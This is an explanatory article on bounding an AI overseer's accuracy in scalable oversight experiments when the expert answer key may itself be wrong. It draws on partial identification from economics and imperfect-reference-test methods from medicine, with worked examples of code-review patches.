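# Bounding overseer accuracy without a gold standard

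## Scoring an overseer when the answer key may be wrong

AI systems now write software, contracts and research reports faster than people can check them, and some of that work is too specialised for the person in charge to follow. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to help a limited judge supervise a more capable system. For example, a second AI might criticise the work, or two AIs might debate it in front of the judge. To test whether such help is useful, researchers run oversight experiments, in which an overseer (a person, an AI system or a team) gives a verdict on each AI output in a batch. They then count how many verdicts were right. The method used to reach the verdicts, whether unaided review, AI critique or debate, is called the oversight protocol.

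Scoring an overseer requires an answer key. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) set out a research agenda based on *sandwiching*, a design in which a non-expert, given some form of help, supervises an AI model that is more capable than the non-expert but less capable than an expert. The expert supplies the answer key. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes this expert as someone who can "reliably evaluate the output". Often no such person exists, and the only specialists available are good at the job but sometimes wrong.

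### One patch, two verdicts

Suppose an AI agent submits a patch, a small change to a program's code, to stop a web shop from charging some customers twice. A reviewer with an AI critic at hand reads the patch and decides whether it is flawed or sound. A senior engineer reads it separately and makes the same decision. The reviewer is the overseer, and the engineer's verdict is the expert label. After 200 patches, the experimenters can fill in an agreement table (the numbers here are invented):

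| | Expert: flawed | Expert: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer flags the patch | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Overseer passes the patch | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The two judges agree on 40 + 130 = 170 patches, or 85%. This share is the overseer's apparent accuracy, A. The remaining 15% is the disagreement rate, d.

The experimenters want to know the overseer's true accuracy, which is the share of patches on which its verdict matches the facts. Accuracy has two components that matter separately. Sensitivity is the share of flawed outputs that a judge flags, and one minus sensitivity is the false approval rate. Specificity is the share of sound outputs that a judge passes. If the engineer were a gold standard, meaning a reference that is always right, the table would give all three: accuracy 85%, sensitivity 40/50 = 80%, and specificity 130/150 = 87%.

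Medicine faced this problem long before AI research did, because new diagnostic tests are usually judged against older tests that also make mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. When the comparator falls short of that, manufacturers should call the same fractions "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". They should also publish the whole table, because a useless test can still have a high agreement figure. If only 10 of the 200 patches were flawed, an overseer who passed everything would agree with a perfect expert 95% of the time but catch none of the flaws.

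Automated tests are an unreliable substitute for an engineer's judgement of code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems in that widely used set that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a later audit of another set, SWE-Bench Pro, found about 30% of tasks broken. Tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked software project maintainers to review AI patches that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected roughly half. A refusal to merge doesn't prove that a patch has a bug, so this figure is not a direct error rate for the tests. METR also had to adjust it for noise in the maintainers' own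 decisions, so the human answer key is inconsistent too. Experienced engineers also found labelling complex and slow in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, though the sample was only 60 reviews.

### Why agreement misleads in both directions

With only two possible verdicts, if the overseer and the expert disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong, and an item they both get wrong is a shared error. Apparent accuracy therefore counts the overseer as wrong when only the expert is wrong, and as right on every shared error.

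Suppose the overseer and the expert are each right on 90% of patches. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of patches, and the overseer looks eight points worse than it is. If they err on exactly the same patches, they always agree and the overseer looks perfect. The overseer's apparent accuracy equals its true accuracy only when it shares exactly half of the expert's errors, and an agreement table doesn't show what fraction it shares.

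Medical statisticians worked out in the 1980s and 1990s how an imperfect reference test distorts measured accuracy. Obradović (2023) reviews their results in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*. Measured accuracy is too low under conditional independence, the assumption that, given the truth, one judge's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. It is too high when the judges' errors correlate strongly, and can be either when they correlate slightly. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* makes the same point about automatic classifiers and warns that independence often can't be assumed when the classifier and the reference draw on the same phenomenon. This also applies to two people reviewing the same patch, since both will tend to miss a bug that appears only when two customers pay at the same instant.

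A COVID-19 test shows how much this can matter. In the final results of the study behind its emergency authorisation, BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test, missed 15.4% of the patients who had tested positive by PCR, the laboratory method. But PCR also misses infections. Assuming it catches 90% of them and gives no false positives, Obradović estimates that the antigen test missed between 20% and 23.9% of infected patients. The published rate was too low because the antigen test also missed most of the infections that PCR missed, and the study counted those patients as correct negatives.

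The opposite mistake is just as much a problem for oversight research, which aims to build protocols whose verdicts are better than the expert's. An overseer who achieves this will disagree with the expert wherever only the expert is wrong, and the scoring will count each of those cases as a failure. A new test that agrees poorly with its comparator may be better or worse than it, and the FDA guidance states that "[t]here is no statistical solution" for telling which.

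### More data and better data

The 85% in the table is uncertain for two reasons. One is sampling error, since a different batch of 200 patches would have given a somewhat different figure. In an example from the FDA guidance, a test detects a condition in 44 of the 51 patients who have it, for an estimated sensitivity of 86.3% and a 95% confidence interval from 74.3% to 93.2%. Ten times as many patients would shrink that interval to about a third of its width.

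The other kind does not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose the engineer mislabelled exactly 12 of the 200 patches. If all 12 are among the 30 disagreements, the overseer was right on 182 patches, or 91%. If all 12 are shared errors, the overseer was right on only 158, or 79%. The table is the same in both cases. With 20,000 patches in the same proportions, the experimenters would know the 85% agreement rate almost exactly, but the two cases would still give accuracies of 91% and 79%.

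Economists call this an identification problem. The term goes back to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated the question of what a finite sample reveals from the question of what complete knowledge of the observable data would reveal. Charles Manski, who considers the second question more fundamental, argued in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992) that a larger sample sharpens the inferences researchers can already make but allows no new kinds of inference. New kinds require new knowledge of the population or a new way of collecting data. In an oversight experiment, that could mean a second expert label on each patch, or evidence about how often engineers of this kind are wrong.

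### Manski's programme

Manski's partial identification uses data and modest assumptions to confine a quantity to a range when they cannot fix it exactly. For most of the twentieth century, researchers instead treated identification as a yes-or-no matter, and when the data and assumptions did not fix a quantity, they usually added assumptions until they did. The identified set contains every value consistent with the data and the stated assumptions, as if the sample were unlimited. Bounds are sharp when they cannot be narrowed without more data or more assumptions.

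Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, recommends starting with only the data and knowledge of how the sample arose, and reporting the range of values they allow, however wide. The researcher then adds one assumption, followed by stronger ones, reporting the new range each time. Each added assumption either narrows the range or leaves it unchanged, and sufficiently strong assumptions reduce it to a point. Readers who reject an assumption can still use the ranges reported before it was added. Manski hopes to establish a domain of consensus, so that people who disagree about the strong assumptions at least agree on what follows from the weak ones.

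Each step makes the conclusions less believable because it relies on stronger assumptions. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Manski (2026) concedes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that the law provides no way to assess credibility. It is most useful when one set of assumptions contains another, since the larger set cannot be more believable than the smaller one, but it does not rank unrelated assumptions.

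Some researchers object to reporting a range instead of a single estimate. In 1954, the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a conservative way to analyze surveys with missing answers, but he later played it down because the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. Manski reports that many researchers still prefer single estimates, and he thinks this is because scientific communities reward strong findings and the public rewards firm recommendations. Cochran's objection has some merit, since a range from 5% to 95% doesn't help anyone choose a protocol. But the range is that wide because the data establish so little, and narrowing it with an assumption nobody believes doesn't solve that problem.

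### A worked example: New York, April 2020

The early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic were a hard case for the method. By 6 April 2020, New York State had tested 1.7% of its population, and 40.8% of those people had tested positive. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) tried to work out how many New Yorkers had caught the virus when few had been tested and the tests were sometimes wrong.

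They began with the tests. Medical sources suggested that false positives were very rare, so they treated every positive result as correct. Negative results were less reliable. There was no firm estimate of the negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, so they assumed it was between 0.6 and 0.9, which would mean that 10% to 40% of the people who tested negative had the virus.

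People who tested positive made up 0.017 × 0.408 = 0.7% of the state. Another 1.0% tested negative, and counting between a tenth and two fifths of them as infected adds 0.1% to 0.4%. The other 98.3% had not taken a test. If we assume nothing about them, any number from none to all could have had the virus, so the infection rate for the whole state lies between 0.8% and about 99.4%.

The assumption that tightened the bound most was that the infection rate among these untested people was no higher than among the tested. This seemed safe because doctors mostly tested patients with symptoms or a known contact. The rate among the tested could be at most 0.408 + 0.4 × 0.592 = 64.5%, so under this assumption the rate for everyone could be no higher than that.

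| Assumption about untested people | Infection rate in New York State |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% to 99.4% |
| Infected at no higher rate than tested people | 0.8% to 64.5% |
| Infected at the same rate as tested people | 46.7% to 64.5% |

Manski and Molinari reported the middle row. The bottom row follows from the same arithmetic and is far narrower, but it requires that the state picked people for testing at random. The state plainly had not, and they did not assume it had. They also tried adding a guess by Anthony Fauci, then a leading US health official, that between a quarter and a half of infections cause no symptoms, along with the assumption that everyone accepted for testing had symptoms. Together, these raised the lower end from 0.8% to 1.1% and left the upper end unchanged. None of the width in these ranges is sampling error, because the figures were complete counts for the state.

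*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2021) showed how much the bounds on prevalence had depended on the apparently cautious range assumed for the accuracy of negative results. If up to 40% of negative results may be wrong, no data can bring the upper bound below 40%, even if every test comes back negative. The assumption also implies that when 10% of tests are positive, the test detects only 22% to 53% of infections, far below any estimate in the medical literature.

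Stoye proposed limiting the test's sensitivity instead, to between 70% and 95%, and letting the predictive value follow from the data. For Illinois on 16 March 2020, when 9.2% of tests had come back positive, Manski and Molinari's upper bound was 45.5%, while Stoye's formula gives about 13%. The two assumptions cannot both be true on those data, since a test with sensitivity in Stoye's range would have a negative predictive value above 0.95. The Law of Decreasing Credibility cannot be used to choose between them, because neither is a stronger version of the other. Outside evidence about the tests can settle the choice, if anything can, and more of it supported Stoye. Assuming a maximum error rate for expert labels carries the same risk, because a number that sounds modest may determine most of the answer.

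Manski's 2020 paper on antibody tests takes a test's sensitivity and specificity as given and bounds its predictive values, such as the chance that a person with a positive result has had the disease. In an oversight experiment, however, the overseer's sensitivity and specificity are the unknowns. Obradović's method fits this case because it bounds the accuracy of a new test when researchers know the reference's accuracy only approximately and make no assumption about how the errors of the two overlap. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) extends this work to panels of AI judges, using outside checks on the judges' error rates to narrow the bounds.

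## Finding every pair of accuracies that fits one agreement table

When two judges each give one of two verdicts, every item falls into one of four groups. In the web-shop example, a reviewer (the overseer) and an engineer (the expert) each called 200 patches flawed or sound:

| Group | Share of patches | Overseer | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree and are right | c | right | right |
| They agree and are wrong (shared errors) | A − c | wrong | wrong |
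| They disagree and the overseer is right | u | right | wrong |
| They disagree and the expert is right | d − u | wrong | right |

The experimenters observed A (85%) and d (15%), but not c or u. As far as they could tell, c could be anything from 0 to A and u anything from 0 to d, and neither constrains the other. The overseer's accuracy is c + u, and the expert's is c + d − u.

### The tilted rectangle

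The two accuracies add up to 2c + d, which lies between d and 2 − d because c runs from 0 to A and A = 1 − d. The overseer's accuracy minus the expert's is 2u − d, which lies between −d and d. On a graph with the overseer's accuracy on the horizontal axis and the expert's on the vertical axis, these four limits form a rectangle tilted at 45 degrees, with corners at (0, d), (d, 0), (A, 1) and (1, A).

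In the web shop example, the engineer is always right at the corner (0.85, 1), and the reviewer is wrong on all 30 disagreements. At (1, 0.85), the reviewer is always right. At (0, 0.15) and (0.15, 0), both judges are wrong on all 170 agreements, and one of them is also wrong on all 30 disagreements.

The table gives no information about how good the reviewer is, because either accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. It does limit how the two can be combined. The reviewer's and engineer's accuracies differ by at most 15 percentage points and add up to between 15% and 185%. The possible pairs form a rectangle that covers 2Ad of the whole square, where A is the agreement rate and d is the disagreement rate. Here that is about a quarter of the square.

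These bounds are sharp. Every pair of accuracies in the rectangle can be produced by marking each patch as truly flawed or truly sound in some way, without changing the table. Knowing all four cells of the table instead of just the agreement rate doesn't tighten the bounds, because any number of the patches in each cell could be flawed. The individual cells help only in bounding sensitivity and specificity separately.

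Experimenters can't ignore the bottom of the rectangle, where both judges are wrong about nearly everything, because real AI judges have scored there. *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, part of the documentation for NTQR, a software package for scoring judges without an answer key, describes a test in which some older models judged whether step-by-step arithmetic written by Google's PaLM 2 contained a mistake. The right answers were known. Gemini Pro and a Mistral model gave the same verdict on 231 of 281 items (82%), but on 192 of those, both had passed faulty arithmetic. Gemini Pro was right on only 59 items (21%) and the Mistral model on 69 (25%). If an experimenter had used either model as the answer key, the other's apparent accuracy would have been 82%.

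### Adding a limit on expert error

Most experimenters would rule out the possibility that an engineer is wrong three times out of four. They can use that knowledge to set an expert error limit, e, the largest share of labels they think could be wrong.

The engineer is wrong on the shared errors and on the disagreements where the reviewer is right. If s is the share of shared errors (so s = A − c), the expert error rate is s + u. The reviewer's accuracy, c + u, can then be written as

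overseer accuracy = A − s + u.

If s + u is at most e, the reviewer's accuracy is lowest when all of the engineer's errors are shared and highest when none are. This gives the main rule:

**A − e ≤ overseer accuracy ≤ A + e**, cut off at 0 and 1.

The same rule follows from thinking about how the score would change if someone corrected the answer key. The corrections would affect at most a share e of the items, so they could raise or lower the score by at most e. For the web shop, with an apparent accuracy of 85%, the rule gives these ranges:

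| Expert error limit | Reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| 20% | 65% to 100% |
| 10% | 75% to 95% |
| 5% | 80% to 90% |
| 0% (a gold standard) | 85% |

The range is twice as wide as the error limit until one end reaches 0 or 100%. If an engineer may be wrong on up to one patch in twenty, the range is ten points wide, as large as many of the differences experimenters hope to find between protocols.

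Knowing the expert's exact error rate, rather than only a maximum, sometimes narrows the range of possible reviewer accuracies. Suppose the engineer is wrong on exactly 20% of the patches. The two judges disagree on only 15%, so both must be wrong on at least 5%, and the reviewer's accuracy is at most 95%. If the exact error rate is no larger than the disagreement rate, knowing it doesn't change the range.

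The limit e can also show that the engineer is more accurate than the reviewer. For the reviewer to be more accurate, the reviewer must be right in more than half of their disagreements. The engineer is wrong each time the reviewer is right in a disagreement, so this can happen on at most a share e of all patches. If e is below d/2, the engineer must therefore be more accurate. In the web shop, d/2 is 7.5%, and a limit of 5% means that the reviewer is right on at most 90% of patches and the engineer on at least 95%.

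An error rate can't prove the opposite unless the engineer is wrong on more than 92.5% of patches. At any realistic error rate, all the engineer's errors might be shared, and the engineer would then be ahead by the full 15 points. To show that a scalable oversight protocol does better than the available experts, experimenters therefore need evidence about which judge was right when the two disagreed, not just a better estimate of the expert's overall error rate.

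Economists have known bounds of this form since the 1990s. In 1995, Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski worked out what can be learned from data when some of the records are wrong. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that they distinguished contaminated data, where errors are independent of the true values, from corrupted data, where they may not be. The A ± e rule allows for corrupted data, so it holds even if the engineer makes mistakes on exactly the patches that the reviewer also finds hard.

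### More than two possible answers

Suppose the judges can now call a patch "sound", "slightly flawed" or "seriously flawed". If they disagree, one may still be right, but both may also be wrong. The two accuracies no longer have to add up to at least d, because both could be zero. The rectangle gains a corner at (0, 0) and becomes a five-sided shape. Its upper limits stay the same.

The A ± e rule also stays the same. Say the judges agree on 170 of 200 patches and the engineer has mislabelled 10. On a mislabelled patch, the reviewer can do one of three things:

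- give the right answer, which adds one to the reviewer's true score compared with the apparent score of 170;
- repeat the engineer's mistake, which subtracts one;
- give a different wrong answer, which changes nothing, because the reviewer had no credit for that patch anyway.

The true score therefore lies between 160 and 180 (80% to 90%), the same range as with two answers. So the rule also works for multiple-choice questions and graded ratings, as long as each item has one right answer.

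### Counting the possibilities

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses whole-number counts instead of shares. A test has a finite number of items, so there are only finitely many ways a judge could have been right or wrong. Each observation rules out some of them.

The paper's example, put in terms of patches, is a single reviewer who flags 4 of 10 patches and passes the other 6. A possible evaluation consists of three numbers: how many patches are truly flawed, how many of those the reviewer flagged, and how many of the sound ones the reviewer passed.

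Before anyone looks at the reviewer's answers, a test of Q items has (Q + 1)(Q + 2)(Q + 3)/6 possible evaluations. For these 10 patches, that is 11 × 12 × 13/6 = 286. The reviewer flagged 4 patches and passed 6, so at most 4 flags and 6 passes can be correct, which leaves 210 evaluations.

Many of those 210 are still impossible because their numbers are inconsistent. For example, one has 7 flawed patches, 3 correct flags and 1 correct pass. If only one of the six passes was correct, the other five passed patches were flawed. Adding the three correctly flagged patches gives 8 flawed patches, not 7. In general, the number of flawed patches must equal the correct flags plus the incorrect passes, so it is fixed once the numbers of correct flags and correct passes are chosen. There are 5 possibilities for the correct flags (0 to 4) and 7 for the correct passes (0 to 6), which leaves 5 × 7 = 35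 evaluations. Elsewhere the paper gives the first two counts as 285 and 235, but a recount confirms 286 and 210.

Even after this reduction, the reviewer's total score can be anything from 0 to 10, so one judge's answers alone place no limit on overall accuracy.

The same counting works for the reviewer and the engineer together. Anywhere from 0 to 170 of the 170 agreements could be correct, and the reviewer could be right in anywhere from 0 to 30 of the disagreements. That gives 171 × 31 = 5,301 possible pairs of scores, out of the 201 × 201 = 40,401 that were conceivable before the experiment. These 5,301 pairs make up the whole-number version of the tilted rectangle. If the engineer made at most 10 mistakes, only 66 pairs are left, and in all of them the reviewer's score is between 160 and 180. With more judges or more labels, the lists soon become too long to write out, and Corrada-Emmanuel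 treats the problem as one of linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest and smallest values of a quantity under many constraints.

### Alarms that need no answer key

Each disagreement means that at least one judge made a mistake. If the reviewer and the engineer disagree on 15% of patches, their error rates must add up to at least 15%, so they can't both be more than 92.5% accurate. A manager who requires 95% accuracy from every judge would know that at least one had fallen short, without knowing the right answer for any patch. Corrada-Emmanuel calls such a check a no-knowledge alarm. It never goes off by mistake if every item has a right answer, but it can't show which judge is at fault.

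But when two judges agree on everything, the rectangle shrinks to the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Their accuracies must be equal but could be anything from 0 to 1, so their agreement can't show that either judge fails an accuracy requirement, however strict. Corrada-Emmanuel goes further, writing that complete agreement excludes no evaluation at all. That isn't quite right if the judges agree item by item, because unequal accuracies are then impossible.

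To demonstrate an alarm, Corrada-Emmanuel took 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two chatbots' answers and choose model a, model b or a tie. The two judges were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors. The panel chose a 5 times, b 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4 chose a 4 times, b 18 times and a tie 3 times. Each judge had to be right on more than a certain percentage of the items in every category: those where a is truly better, those where b is, and the true ties.

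An answer key for 25 items can have 351 mixtures of a, b and tie. For each mixture, the method checks whether both judges could meet the requirement. If no mixture allows this, the alarm goes off. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that this happens for any requirement above 46%.

The counts don't support that figure. Suppose the correct key has 6 items for a, 15 for b and 4 ties. Then the judges could have done this well:

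| Judge | Items where a is better (6) | Items where b is better (15) | Ties (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 5 right | 10 right | 4 right |
| GPT-4 | 4 right | 15 right | 3 right |

The lowest success rate in this table is two thirds, so both judges could have met a requirement of 50% or even 65%. No other key gives a higher minimum, because for both judges to exceed two thirds in every category, the key could have at most 5 items for a, 14 for b and 4 ties, which is only 23 items. The correct threshold is therefore about 67%.

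This also affects the claim in Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) that a 50% requirement would set off the alarm on the same 25 items. That paper also gives the item-by-item agreement counts, which can reveal conflicts that totals don't show. For instance, two judges might each choose *a* ten times and a tie ten times without ever agreeing on an item. The 50% claim still fails, because the key with 6, 15 and 4 also fits those counts.

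Both judges did badly when measured against the human experts' majority vote. GPT-4 was right on about 14% of the ties, and the panel was right on 25% of the items where the experts preferred a. A correctly computed alarm set at 50% would have missed both failures. The alarms' logic is sound, but with so few constraints, a judge can fall far below the requirement without triggering one.

The expert's labels can take the place of one of the judges. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) proposed using this kind of logic to test an answer key that may be wrong or tampered with. Corrada-Emmanuel enters the key as one more test taker, so if the alarm goes off, the fault may lie with the key or with the judges. The engineer's labels are treated the same way in the rectangle, as answers from another test taker who may be wrong.

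Corrada-Emmanuel also wants researchers who build answer keys from disagreeing experts to publish the highest accuracy that all of those experts could have reached. That would usefully supplement the usual agreement rate. MT-Bench's human experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time, and two judges with that agreement rate can't average more than 90% accuracy. This limit assumes that each comparison has a correct verdict, either that one chatbot's answer was better or that the two were tied.

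### Items with no single right answer

Everything so far assumes that each question has a single right answer, but some questions don't, and a judge can't have an accuracy on those. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may know "cheesehead" as a wartime slur. Both answers are reasonable, and more expertise wouldn't settle the matter.

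For such items, Guerdan and colleagues count a verdict as correct if it matches any answer that is right under a reasonable reading of the instructions. In their simulation, scoring against a single label made AI models look worse than they were by this standard, and the gap grew with the share of items that had several valid answers.

Their definition can be added to the A ± e rule. An expert error is now a label that no reasonable reading supports. If the reviewer agrees with a valid label, the reviewer is right, so the lower end stays at A − e. The upper end has to move, because two judges who disagree may now both be right. If a share i of the items have more than one valid answer, then

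**A − e ≤ overseer accuracy ≤ A + e + i**, again cut off at 0 and 1.

In the web shop, suppose that at most 5% of the labels are wrong and that 10 of the 200 patches could reasonably be called either flawed or sound. The reviewer's accuracy is then between 80% and 95%, instead of 80% and 90%. If the experimenters can identify those 10 patches and find that the judges disagreed on only 4 of them, the upper end falls to 92%. Guerdan and colleagues also found much narrower bounds when they knew which items were indeterminate than when they knew only how many there were. One way to find indeterminate items is to look for disagreement among several raters, although raters also disagree when some of them make mistakes.

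The alarms are less robust because they count every disagreement as proof of an error. Both verdicts can be right on an indeterminate item, so a batch containing such items may set off an alarm even when neither judge has made an error.

Collecting more forced choices, where each rater must choose one answer, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic and 40% say it isn't. Every rater may have a definite view, or 30% may think both answers are reasonable and choose between them at random. In the second case, 75% of raters would accept "toxic" and 55% would accept "not toxic", but the votes would be the same. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that forced choices show which answers raters find acceptable only if the instructions cover every case where a rater finds more than one answer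 reasonable. Otherwise, infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same votes, however many people take part.

This can change which AI judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues' method lets raters mark every answer they find reasonable. In the final version of their study, with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, they found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced choices could give a judge 31% worse than one chosen by their method. The existing datasets didn't record which answers the human raters would have accepted, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions, based on how AI judges behaved when asked both ways. The 31% is therefore a possible loss under those assumptions and wasn't measured directly.

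The remedies take fairly little work. Experimenters can add an answer such as "depends on the specification" and state when to use it, which gives ambiguous items a single right answer again. The A ± e rule then applies unchanged, since it allows more than two answers. If they have already collected forced-choice ratings, they can ask raters to rate a small part of the batch both ways. In the study's experiments, about 100 ratings collected both ways were enough to choose AI judges almost as well as with complete data.

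How much this matters depends on the question the judges are asked. Whether a patch can charge a customer twice is a matter of fact, even if no available engineer can work it out, so ordinary bounds on accuracy make sense. Whether the patch is good enough to merge depends partly on taste. For a question like that, experimenters can name the authority whose decision counts, such as the project's lead maintainer after a full review. The expert error limit is then the largest share of labels that this maintainer might overturn, and the bounds describe how often the overseer's verdict matches the maintainer's decision.

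## Bounding false approvals and false alarms separately

When flaws are rare, an overseer can judge almost every patch correctly and still approve many of the flawed ones. Overall accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common flaws are:

accuracy = flaw rate × sensitivity + (1 − flaw rate) × specificity.

Suppose 2% of patches are flawed. A reviewer who catches half the flawed patches and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones is 98% accurate. A more cautious reviewer, who catches every flawed patch but wrongly flags 3% of the sound ones, is 97.1% accurate, so choosing by accuracy would favor the first reviewer, who approves half the flawed patches.

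A guaranteed minimum accuracy doesn't help much either. All of a reviewer's errors might be false approvals, so the false approval rate can be as high as (1 − accuracy) ÷ flaw rate. If 2% of patches are flawed, accuracy must be at least 99.8% to guarantee a false approval rate of 10% or less. The A ± e rule, which places the overseer's accuracy within e of its apparent accuracy, could give that guarantee only if the expert mislabelled at most 0.2% of patches.

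Experimenters therefore need separate bounds on the false approval rate and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs that a judge flags (one minus specificity). If they know the expert's sensitivity and specificity, Obradović's method gives sharp bounds on both rates. The method builds on a general result that Philip Cross and Charles Manski published in 2002.

### Recovering the flaw rate

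Suppose the web shop's reviewer and engineer each judge 1,000 patches, with these invented results:

| | Engineer flags | Engineer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags | 150 | 40 | 190 |
| Reviewer passes | 50 | 760 | 810 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If the engineer were always right, the reviewer's sensitivity would be 150/200 = 75% and the specificity 760/800 = 95%. Suppose instead that the engineer catches 90% of flawed patches and passes 95% of sound ones.

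The engineer's 200 flags then include some false alarms. If π is the share of patches that are truly flawed, the engineer flags 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) of all patches. This must equal 0.20, so

π = (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 17.6%.

About 176.5 of the 1,000 patches are therefore flawed and 823.5 are sound. Fractional counts are fine here because the method works with shares. The engineer caught 158.8 of the flawed patches, missed 17.6, and flagged 41.2 sound ones.

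This step also checks the assumptions. An engineer with these error rates would flag at least 5% of any batch, even one with no flaws, and at most 90%. If the engineer had flagged only 3%, the assumed sensitivity and specificity could not both be right.

The estimated flaw rate is sensitive to the assumed specificity when flaws are rare. If the engineer had flagged 6% of the patches, the formula would give a flaw rate of 1.2%. Raising the engineer's assumed specificity from 95% to 96% would nearly double that to 2.3%.

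### Bounding the hidden cells

The experimenters now know how many flawed patches are among the engineer's 200 flags and how many are among the 800 passes. They don't know how many of the flawed patches in each group the reviewer approved.

Of the 200 patches that the engineer flagged, 41.2 are sound. The reviewer flagged 150 of them. If all 41.2 sound patches are among those 150, the reviewer correctly flagged 150 − 41.2 = 108.8 patches. If none are, all 150 flags are correct.

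Of the 800 patches the engineer passed, 17.6 are flawed. The reviewer flagged 40 of the 800, and those 40 could include all of the flawed patches or none of them.

| Group | Patches | Truly flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 150 | 108.8 to 150 |
| Only the engineer flags | 50 | 8.8 to 50 |
| Only the reviewer flags | 40 | 0 to 17.6 |
| Neither flags | 760 | 0 to 17.6 |

Altogether, the reviewer caught between 108.8 and 167.6 of the 176.5 flaws. Sensitivity is therefore between 61.7% and 95.0%, and the false approval rate is between 5.0% and 38.3%. The apparent false approval rate was 25%.

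These bounds are sharp because any number of flaws possible in the "both flag" group can occur with any number possible in the "only the reviewer flags" group.

This works only if both judges label the same patches. If the experimenters knew only the totals, 176.5 flawed patches and 190 flags from the reviewer, sensitivity could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the reviewer might have flagged every flawed patch or none of them.

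### Why the two bounds form a line

The reviewer flagged exactly 190 patches, so each additional flaw among them means one fewer false alarm. If the reviewer caught 108.8 flaws, the other 81.2 flags were false alarms, and specificity is 90.1%. If the reviewer caught 167.6, there were only 22.4 false alarms, and specificity is 97.3%. Between these two ends, the possible pairs lie on a straight line:

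specificity = 0.769 + 0.214 × sensitivity.

A graph of sensitivity against specificity therefore shows a line segment, running from 61.7% sensitivity and 90.1% specificity to 95.0% sensitivity and 97.3% specificity. Reporting only the two separate ranges implies that any sensitivity in the first could go with any specificity in the second, but most of those combinations are impossible. Even the apparent sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 95% can't both be true, although each lies within its range, because together they imply 132.4 correct flags and 41.2 false alarms, a total of about 174 flags instead of 190.

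For some calculations, the rectangle gives the same bounds as the segment. Accuracy rises with both sensitivity and specificity, so its lowest and highest values, 85.1% and 96.9%, are at the two ends of the segment. The A ± e rule gives the same range, since the judges agree on 91% of the patches and the engineer's error rate is 5.9%.

The loss appears when the reviewer later screens a new batch alone and the experimenters want to estimate how many of the new patches are flawed. They can use the flaw-rate formula again, with the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity in place of the engineer's:

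| Share of the new batch that the reviewer flags | Flaw rate, using the segment | Flaw rate, using the rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 17.6% exactly | 10.7% to 27.6% |
| 30% | 29.6% to 38.9% | 23.7% to 46.3% |

In the 19% row, the reviewer flags the same share as in the original experiment. Every point on the segment then implies the same flaw rate, even though the reviewer's sensitivity is still uncertain by 33 percentage points. Obradović proves that the segment gives a narrower range than the rectangle whenever the test is informative and its accuracy is not already known exactly.

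This use assumes that the reviewer is as good on the new batch as on the old one. That assumption would fail if, for example, the new batch came from a more capable AI whose bugs were subtler. Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure how well a test works on very sick patients and then use it on people with mild symptoms.

The segment also limits what the experiment can show about whether the reviewer is better than the engineer. At one end, the reviewer has higher sensitivity and specificity than the engineer, and at the other end, both are lower. Obradović proves that a single study of this kind can never show that the new test beats its reference on both measures, though it can sometimes show this for one. If the engineer catches at least half the flaws, the study can show that the reviewer has higher sensitivity only if the reviewer passes fewer patches in total than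 the number of flaws the engineer missed. A reviewer could do that by flagging nearly every patch, but this would produce a huge number of false alarms.

### When the expert's accuracy is uncertain

Experimenters will rarely know an engineer's exact sensitivity or specificity. They may be more comfortable giving ranges, such as 85% to 95% for sensitivity and 93% to 97% for specificity. The method then calculates a segment for every pair of values in those ranges and takes the union of the segments. Obradović shows that this union is still sharp.

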